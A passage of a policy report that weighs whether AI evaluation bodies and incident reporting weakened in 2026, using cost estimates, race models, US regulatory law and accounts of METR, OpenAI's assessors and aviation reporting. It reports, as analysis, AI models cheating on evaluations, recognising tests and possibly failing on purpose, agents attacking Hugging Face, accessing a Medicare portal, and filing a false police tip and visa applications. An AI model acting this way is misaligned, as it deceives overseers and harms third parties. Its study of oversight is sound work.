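Nobody has measured how much a frontier developer gains from a shared institution, but there is some theoretical reason to expect that the developer captures only part of the benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in customer chatbots. The agencies bear the cost when a chatbot gives bad legal advice. The supplier profits from making the model safer only through the fees it negotiates with the agencies, so it may invest too little. But competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

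In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, so it is a better guide to rules for chatbots than for AI models that could attack a power grid.

### Estimating one loss

One can estimate the loss from weakening an evaluation body by multiplying the chance that a new model has a serious flaw, the damage the flaw would do, the fall in the share of flaws that evaluators detect, and the share of findings that lead the developer to fix or withhold the model.

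The numbers in this example are illustrative. If a release has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that would cause $5 billion in damage, the expected loss without testing is $100 million. If evaluators detect 60% of such flaws and developers always act on the findings, the expected loss falls to $40 million. If weaker institutions detect only 30%, it is $70 million, so the weakening adds $30 million per release. If developers act on only half of the findings, the weakening adds $15 million.

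| Change to one input, with the others as first stated | Added expected loss per release |
|---|---|
| No change | $30 million |
| Findings change the release half the time | $15 million |
| Findings never change the release | Nothing |
| The chance of a serious flaw is 0.2% | $3 million |
| The damage is $50 billion | $300 million |
| Detection falls to 50% instead of 30% | $10 million |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, modest uncertainty about each one makes the result very uncertain. If the chance is 0.5% to 5%, the damage is $1 billion to $20 billion, detection falls by 10 to 40 percentage points, and findings matter between 25% and 100% of the time, then the added loss per release is between $125,000 and $400 million. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but anyone who quotes a single figure leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs to know.

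A substitute can shrink the loss or remove it. Suppose a second evaluator catches half of the flaws that get past the first. If the second evaluator was already working before the first weakened, the added loss falls from $30 million to $15 million. If it started work because the first had declined, 35% of flaws now get through, down from 40% before the decline, so the public is slightly safer.

An average detection rate can also mislead. The same $100 million expected loss could come from a 1.9% chance of a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of an $81 billion catastrophe. The added loss is about $6 million if evaluators become worse only at finding the lesser flaws, but about $24 million if they become worse only at finding the much rarer catastrophic ones. An evaluation body that drops its hardest tests and keeps the routine ones could therefore lose most of its value while publishing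 as many reports as before.

The estimate should also subtract the costs of testing. If stricter tests wrongly held back 1% of releases, at a cost of $200 million each in delayed sales and benefits, weaker tests would save an average of $2 million per release. Dividing a testing body's budget, such as the US centre's, by the number of models it examines gives a rough estimate of the cost of restoring the tests. If that cost is $10 million per release and findings matter half the time, restoring the tests pays for itself only when the chance of a serious flaw is above about 1.3%.

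The estimate also helps explain why a developer might not pay to restore the tests. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers would make it bear a tenth of any damage. It would then lose only $3 million of the $30 million from weaker testing, so it would not spend $10 million to restore the tests. If it bore half the damage, it would lose $15 million and would pay for them. The size of the externality therefore depends partly on liability law, which a legislature can change without setting up a testing scheme.

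Some regulators doubt that agencies should publish figures of this kind. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting certain emissions, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency argued that such values conveyed more certainty than it had, and it continued to report the emissions reductions themselves. Critics accused it of treating the benefits as worthless. Evaluation bodies could reasonably take a middle course by reporting any measured fall in detection alongside a dollar range and the assumptions behind it.

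### What models of AI races add

The five developers had a fixed gain and a fixed cost, but in a race, what a developer loses by being careful depends on how careful its rivals are. Several researchers have modelled this mathematically and disagree about how much outside help developers need.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. "Enmity", written e, ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

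Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team lowers its safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk. With n teams, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) when μ < en. If μ and e are both 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Cutting enmity (e) to 0.5 reduces it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust between teams and merging them. Their result supports making caution less of a disadvantage, but it does not show that the state is the right party to do this, because they do not model a regulator.

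They also conclude, surprisingly, that sharing information about capabilities can raise the risk. If every team knows every team's capability, their formulas give a risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five, with μ and e still at 1. Knowing that a rival is close behind tempts the leader to cut corners. This looks like an argument against evaluation bodies that publish what each model can do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy makes restraint harder. In its model, two firms continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. If new capabilities stay hidden for a time, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break off from joint restraint. The timing differs from that in *Racing to the Precipice*,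 where each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and respond to one another, so the 2026 model, in which firms watch each other and adjust, seems closer to their situation.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that self-interest can be enough to make the leading firm pause without government intervention. Both firms race when the danger of disaster is low, but when it is high, the only stable outcome of the type they study is for the leader to pause and let safety research catch up. At levels in between, either outcome can be stable. This is a serious point against regulation, but the externality limits it. The firms consider only their own lost profits, so a danger can be too small to slow them and still be very large for everyone else.

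*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) addresses regulation most directly. In its model, developers either follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them multiplies a developer's speed by s but brings a probability p of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers tend to copy whoever does well.

When the final prize is near and large, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability that a reckless developer loses the prize after reaching it. Two reckless developers reach the prize s times as fast as two careful ones, so careful development is better for both if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a reckless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so caution spreads by itself only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If recklessness makes developers 50% faster, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%.

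- Above 78%, developers are careful anyway and a rule changes nothing.
- Between 33% and 78%, developers are reckless although they would all do better if they were careful, so a rule helps.
- Below 33%, recklessness pays for the developers as a group, and a rule that forbids it lowers their welfare. At a 20% risk, for example, they expect 1.2 times what careful developers get.

A rule helps under a wider range of conditions when there are more than two teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain one reckless team that wins. The results change more sharply if the prize is far off. Han and colleagues find a range in which developers are too cautious for their collective good and stricter monitoring makes matters worse.

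The paper's warning about needless regulation deserves weight, but its measure of welfare is the racers' average payoff. It also considers disasters whose harm the racers share, and the thresholds for a near prize do not change in that case. Counting losses to people outside the race, however, would shrink the range in which recklessness is best, possibly to nothing if a disaster could kill many people. A regulator would also need to know p to use the thresholds, and without working evaluation bodies it would have to guess.

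In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two reasons developers race. A developer that speeds up improves its chance of a commercial prize at its rivals' expense, and bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. If just one developer adopts that limit, the probability falls only to 57%.

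Gan takes the 75% from another group's worked example and also runs the model at 25%, where racing matters less, so these percentages are not forecasts. Only the type of problem carries over to the five developers. Gan calls this a "hazard externality", but the losses in the model fall on other developers, so an agreement that bound them all would solve the problem. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because each developer would gain by breaking it. The calculation leaves out losses to the public, which would strengthen the case for a limit.

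Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but does not limit the speed of development. If such measures raised each developer's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%. Developers would cancel part of the benefit by racing faster as conditions became safer. A stronger evaluation body might also lead them to race faster, which the simple estimate of $30 million per release does not account for.

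*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all contests and arms races, whereas shared safety benchmarks, evaluation platforms and joint testing could favour cooperation. *Racing to the Precipice* is the closest to a winner-takes-all contest, since only one team can build the first AI. In the two 2026 models, developers can gain without winning. Fudenberg and Koh's firms both earn profits until a disaster, and Gan's developers keep some value without the prize as long as no catastrophe occurs. If several developers can prosper side by side, each loses less by finishing second, and so loses less by being careful. In Gan's main scenario, cutting the prize from half to a quarter of what the industry stands to gain lowers the risk from 75% to about 49%.

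### What an American agency has to prove

A US federal agency that wants to regulate must start with a version of the same analysis. President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 directs the agency to identify the problem, including any "failures of private markets or public institutions", and to assess how significant it is. Dudley (2023), in *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility*, defends this step because without it, special interests or officials who see only their own agency's mission can drive a rule. The order was still in use on September 8, 2026, when *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, applied the order's definitions to pending rules.

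Circular A-4 gives agencies detailed instructions for the analysis. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, revised the circular in November 2023 but withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 text, an agency should say whether its rule addresses a significant market failure or another compelling public need. Market failures include externalities, public goods, market power and inadequate information. The agency should describe the failure, with numbers where feasible, and show that intervention is likely to do more good than harm. It should also consider alternatives to federal regulation, such as the courts or the states.

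To justify a rule on pre-release testing, the agency would have to do more than call safety a public good. It would need evidence of what developers gain from evaluation, what it costs them, and why an industry body has not corrected the underinvestment. It could also argue that buyers lack adequate information, since they can't tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one.

The order treats a rule as economically significant if, among other criteria, its annual effect on the economy is $100 million or more. A rule that restored the lost detection would reach that level with four releases a year at $30 million per release, or seven at $15 million.

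Individual agencies can add to these demands. An April 2026 Department of Transportation rule requires regulations to be narrowly tailored to identified market failures or to duties imposed by Congress, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). Officials must provide a cost-benefit analysis or explain why the safety need makes one unnecessary. They must also identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke for each significant new regulation.

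Congress has no such obligation. According to Mondaq, the duty to compare costs and benefits comes from executive orders and is separate from what a statute requires. The Clean Air Act, for example, directs the EPA to set pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health. Congress could likewise require tests of frontier models without proving a market failure.

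The order's reference to public institutions also matters because government, as well as the market, can weaken an evaluation body. If the body weakens because developers will not pay for it or give it access, that is a market failure. But if it weakens because officials keep developers from sharing their models or keep evaluators from publishing, government is at fault, and an agency that blamed the market would regulate the wrong party.

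## Judging whether evaluation bodies have weakened

Five signs help show whether an evaluation body has weakened: its access to models, its independence, its money and skilled staff, what it publishes, and whether anyone has to act on its findings. Each needs to be compared with a baseline, because a body that has always been short of money has not weakened just because it still is.

| Sign | Change for the worse | Not enough by itself |
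|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Evaluators see fewer models, see them later or for less time, or lose sight of training records and internal reasoning | A developer replaces one competent evaluator with another |
| Independence | Someone with a stake in the result gains power to choose, pay, dismiss or edit the evaluators | Evaluators know people at the companies they test |
| Money and skilled staff | Budget or expertise falls behind the number and difficulty of the models | A director leaves and a qualified successor takes over |
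| Publication | Findings of a kind that used to come out stop, come late or lose their substance | Evaluators leave out instructions for an attack |
| Duty to act | A developer or agency that had to respond to findings no longer has to, or officials stop consulting the evaluators | Nobody ever had to respond |

Independence is the hardest of these to judge from outside, because an honest evaluator and a compliant one can both publish a clean report. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe several ways an evaluator can lose it. The evaluator may depend on regular contracts from one AI company, or its staff may hold shares in a company they test or later take jobs there. They cite as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of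 fraud. A government body doesn't depend on clients, but politicians can replace its director or cut its budget.

### The American centre, step by step

The US centre has had three names since 2023. The first change, in June 2025, affected none of the five signs.

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials felt he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, in a story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. There are reasonable grounds for not letting a former Anthropic employee run the office that tests Anthropic and its rivals, but neither account gives them as the reason. If the officials are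 right about the feud, the removal counts against the centre's independence. The removal also began a long gap in leadership. The next director resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, was filling in, as ABC News reported.

In May the Commerce Department took down a notice of agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials ordered the removal, according to the Journal's sources. Outsiders can no longer easily check which companies agreed to take part, but the removal is not known to have reduced the centre's access to models. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as it always had.

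The change in June was more serious. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. Until then the centre could share findings with the public and other researchers. The instruction seemed temporary because it was tied to the executive order, but the centre was still publishing nothing five months later. Keeping attack instructions secret does not require withholding every assessment, and officials could have removed the dangerous passages and released the rest. Because the instruction came from outside the centre, this was suppression on the Journal's account, though officials may yet give a good public reason for it.

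Internal testing continued throughout, so a developer can still fix a flaw that the centre reports privately, and an agency can still prepare for a danger it hears about. Rival developers, businesses and the public receive none of this information.

Even inside government, the centre's findings seem to have had little influence. Transformer describes how the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and no law obliges any official or developer to listen to the centre.

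The second renaming, which put "Super Intelligence" into the centre's name, is as weak a sign of weakening as the first. President Trump had begun calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and agencies followed. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last revised on September 30, 2026, applies the new term to all of the agency's AI work and still lists testing and evaluation as part of that work.

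The informal reporting to the White House, which became public in November, is more directly relevant to independence. The evidence for it comes from two anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. No one has identified a finding that the White House altered. But an informal line of command is worse for independence than a formal one, because it leaves no record of who asked for what.

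### Whether closeness could help

The best argument for the new arrangement is that it may give the centre more influence. The people who decided what to do about Mythos were in the White House or could influence the president, while the centre's staff had only a minor part in the discussion. If those staff now talk to the White House directly, their findings may reach someone who can use them, and a president who values the work may ask Congress to fund more of it.

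Britain offers some support for this. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer treats such links as one source of the institute's influence. But the British institute publishes findings, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers did. When the American centre is close to the White House but reports informally and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House used a finding, ignored it or pressured the people who wrote it.

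If closeness were helping the centre, one would expect a bigger budget, a permanent director, or a decision about a model that officials attributed to the centre's tests. In November it still had a budget of $10 million a year and an acting director. The arrangement was new then, so this is only slight evidence against the argument that closeness helps.

### How far the British institute is ahead

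Reports differ on how much more funding the British institute has than its American counterpart. ABC News puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. Transformer puts it at almost six times, and says the British institute has more than three times the staff.

Most of the disagreement comes from the American figure. The centre receives $10 million a year from Congress. In 2026 it could also draw on a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so Transformer counts $15 million. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint gives the British institute's annual budget as about £66 million, or roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times the $15 million figure and 8.8 times the $10 million one. With the $10 million figure, a ratio of eight would put the British budget nearer $80 million, a difference that rounding or another exchange rate could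 explain.

The $10 million figure is the better measure of lasting capacity, because a loan runs out and someone has to repay it. The centre is small on either figure, but neither shows a cut, and the loan gave it more to spend in 2026. Its capacity has declined because staff have left, including two directors in one year.

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, according to Transformer. This is weak evidence about the centre's skill, because it may have reported flaws that the companies chose not to mention. It is better evidence that the British tests are of some use, since a developer gains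 little by crediting an outsider with finding flaws that don't exist.

Money does not protect access, however, as the 17-day interruption in September showed.

### Who pays the independent evaluators

Private evaluators have grown much faster than the US centre. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started in 2022. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Even so, the six-month total is about seven times what Congress gives the US centre annually.

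Skilled people are harder to get than money, so an evaluator that raises five times as much does not become five times as capable. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and that Barnes has said it was struggling to hire enough researchers.

METR takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and several funders close to effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement that has put increasing weight on the dangers of AI. The companies do give METR access to their models and many free tokens, the units of text by which they measure use. METR acknowledges this and says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. A developer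 can therefore threaten METR's ability to do its work by withholding access or tokens, even though it doesn't fund METR.

Developers can also limit what METR publishes. For a risk report in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. But without this restriction, the companies might not have shown the evidence to anyone.

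Other evaluators do take developers' money. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic defended this as urgent, conceded that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic deserves credit for the concession, but it can still decline to renew Faculty's contract.

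### The attacks on evaluators' ties

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics also singled out individuals at METR for their ties to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR.

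METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small world and people who have worked at these companies are well placed to test their models.

The complaint about company ties is partly fair. An evaluator should disclose any marriage or recent job that ties a staff member to a developer, and should probably keep that person off the relevant case. The complaint about effective altruism suggests the opposite bias, because people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to exaggerate a developer's dangers than to hide them. Neither complaint shows that METR has become less independent. Its staff came from the big developers from the start, and its findings have often embarrassed those companies. For example, METR reported that an unreleased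 OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by getting at hidden information.

Even unfair attacks on evaluators can do damage. If officials come to see every experienced evaluator as compromised, they may choose one with no ties but also no expertise.

### What became of the promise to embed evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. Until then, developers had mostly brought in outsiders to check particular models for flaws that the developers had missed. An evaluator inside a company could also watch how it trains models and responds to warnings.

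In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

Within three weeks OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Before OpenAI would name them, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had parted ways with three people for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Mowshowitz quotes the report in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a newsletter article openly suspicious of OpenAI.

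OpenAI said an internal investigation confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It later spoke of a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

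The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he challenged the company to put any specific concern in writing.

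Outsiders can't settle this, because a company may have legal reasons not to describe an employee's misconduct and a dismissed employee has reasons to play it down. But the dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whichever side is right, because evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. This is one party's claim, but it is easy to believe, since those colleagues had just watched three people leave without a public explanation.

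The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with outside researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. It did not. On November 16 the company named METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

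- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI is training them. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it finds.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward.
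- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its own models after training.

Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. They can learn far more from this access than from sending questions to a finished product.

The assessors can also see less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The researchers had asked for clear rules about contact with outsiders.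 This rule is clear, but it discourages employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that the assessors are credible and that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Outsiders have gained access since August, but less than Altman promised. That shortfall matters only so far as others relied on the promise, for instance if legislators held back because of it, and two months is a short time in which to show that.

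### How much the tests can find

The loss from weaker evaluation also depends on how good the evaluation was, and evaluators themselves acknowledge its limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as researchers move from single models to systems of many agents, because each added part brings more variation.

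Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models have also begun to cheat on tests and to recognise when someone is testing them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A model that behaves well only when observed will pass a test of its behaviour and may then do harm in use. It is somewhat easier to test what a model can do than what it will do, because a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can. Failing to break in is weaker evidence, because the model might have failed on purpose.

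In the earlier example, halving a detection rate of 60% added $30 million to the expected loss per release. If the tests had originally caught only 10% of serious flaws, halving that rate would add $5 million. Anyone who claims that weakening an evaluation body caused a large loss therefore has to argue that its tests used to catch a large share of serious flaws, and few evaluators would claim a detection rate near 60%.

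The forum post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation, a favourite project of people worried about extinction, has ended up helping the AI companies. If companies can point to friendly testers instead of accepting limits, weaker testing might be an improvement. A reader of the post objected that evaluators' work often helped to get existing regulations passed and taken seriously.

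The criticism applies more to tests that predict a model's behaviour than to investigations of what a model has already done. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood Research had internal records, and they found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack over several days. METR's November report examined how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own model development, and it prompted calls for new regulation. Losing access to a company's records may therefore harm the public more than losing a week of pre-release questions and answers.

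### A verdict on each sign

| Sign | US centre | UK institute | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | No known loss | Interrupted, then restored | Better, within limits that developers set |
| Independence | Probably worse | No known change | Mixed: METR refuses developers' money, Faculty takes it |
| Money and skilled staff | No known cut in money; worse in leadership and staff | Strong | Far more money, too few people |
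| Publication | Much worse | Continues | Continues, with some company control |
| Duty to act | Never existed; little influence | Never existed; more influence | Never existed |

The claim that evaluation bodies have weakened is too broad. There is good evidence for only one, the American centre, and it is strongest on publication, where the centre stopped a specific practice on instructions from above. The removal of a director and an informal line to the White House justify suspicion about the centre's independence and a congressional inquiry, but they do not show that anyone has corrupted the tests. Private evaluators were in a stronger position in November 2026 than a year earlier, although OpenAI's dismissals may have made its employees less willing to talk to them.

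The gap in the last row existed from the beginning. A legislature might want to close it by requiring someone to respond to findings, but it could not justify that requirement by saying the institutions had declined.

Some of what the American centre no longer publishes may reach the public anyway, since the British institute and METR examine many of the same companies' models. That reduces the loss, perhaps by a lot. But METR needs the developers' permission. And if Politico's report about September is right, the government that stopped the American centre from publishing has already put pressure on one of the centre's substitutes.

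## Judging whether incident reporting has weakened

Evaluators miss some flaws, so developers and governments also have to learn from past failures. Companies, users and victims can all report these failures, as Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Civil aviation has had incident reporting systems for fifty years. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot of incident reporting for AI and cited aviation as the example to follow, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

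### What a reporting channel does

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to other airlines. The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings across airlines.

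A useful channel has five functions:

- **Defining an incident**, so that people in different companies report the same kinds of event. The American system takes reports of anything that a pilot, controller or mechanic thinks reduced safety, including near-misses.
- **Setting a deadline.** Memories fade and companies overwrite logs. A pilot who wants legal protection has to report within ten days.
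- **Protecting candour**, because people rarely report their own mistakes if the report becomes the case against them.
- **Pooling reports.** One airline may see a failure once and think it a fluke, while an analyst with reports from twenty airlines can see a pattern.
- **Returning lessons** to people who can act on them. Analysts at NASA, the US space agency, send out alerts, publish a newsletter and keep a public database with the names removed.

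The analysis of incident reports is easy to neglect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. That also requires reconstructing the causes of each event and looking for patterns across many of them, work that has barely begun in AI safety. In 2009, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found a similar problem in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was getting too little from one of its reporting programmes, partly because it could not analyse the reports nationally.

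### How aviation protects people who report

Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot can prove that he or she reported within ten days.

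This is a narrow bargain. The pilot escapes the regulator's penalty for an honest mistake, but anyone the mistake injured can still sue.

Airlines also run their own programmes under agreements with the FAA. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each employee's report. If the committee accepts it, the employee normally gets retraining or some other correction instead of punishment. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in October 2008, after the company and the pilots' union failed to agree on when a pilot who reported could still face discipline. Pilots at several other airlines, including Delta and Comair, had also lost their programmes. After a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, the FAA pressed airlines and unions to adopt these programmes, and American and Delta later restored theirs.

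Reporting channels at those airlines did weaken. Pilots had been filing reports until the programmes ended, and anyone could compare the periods before and after. The loss was partial, because pilots could still report to NASA.

### Four AI cases and their delays

The delay between an AI incident and its publication has three parts: from the event to its detection, from detection to notice (telling the people affected or the authorities), and from notice to publication. Each has a different remedy. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, also finds several timelines in a single case.

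That case began on July 18, 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A spam filter caught the tip before any homicide investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published a report on October 9. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. But Anthropic was unaware of the submission for the first 72 of the 81 days it took to notify them. A rule requiring developers to report incidents within three days of discovery would have brought the notice forward by only six days.

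The visa applications came to light in the same week. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Claude models submitted 20 incomplete applications through a State Department website, and that the department processed none of them. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative commentary site PJ Media, cites a State Department official who put 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Hoefer gives the months but not the years, which reads as though all 20 were filed in 2026. The official's dates are more specific, and if they are right, most of the applications went undetected for about 13 months.

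An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on June 18, 2026, and OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10. *Profitable Panic*, a post on a commentary blog that plays down the recent incidents, counts 84 days between the two dates and notes that the agent reached non-public files. That count doesn't show when OpenAI noticed the access. The company may have monitored poorly but reported promptly once it noticed in September, or it may have noticed in June and waited more than two months to tell the government.

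OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it, and it announced this the next day.

| Case | Event to detection by the developer | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Unclear: 84 days from event to notice | Unclear | 20 days at most |
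| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Visa applications | About 13 months for 19 of them, 4 to 5 months for the other | About 1 to 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the attack | 1 day at most | Same day at the latest |

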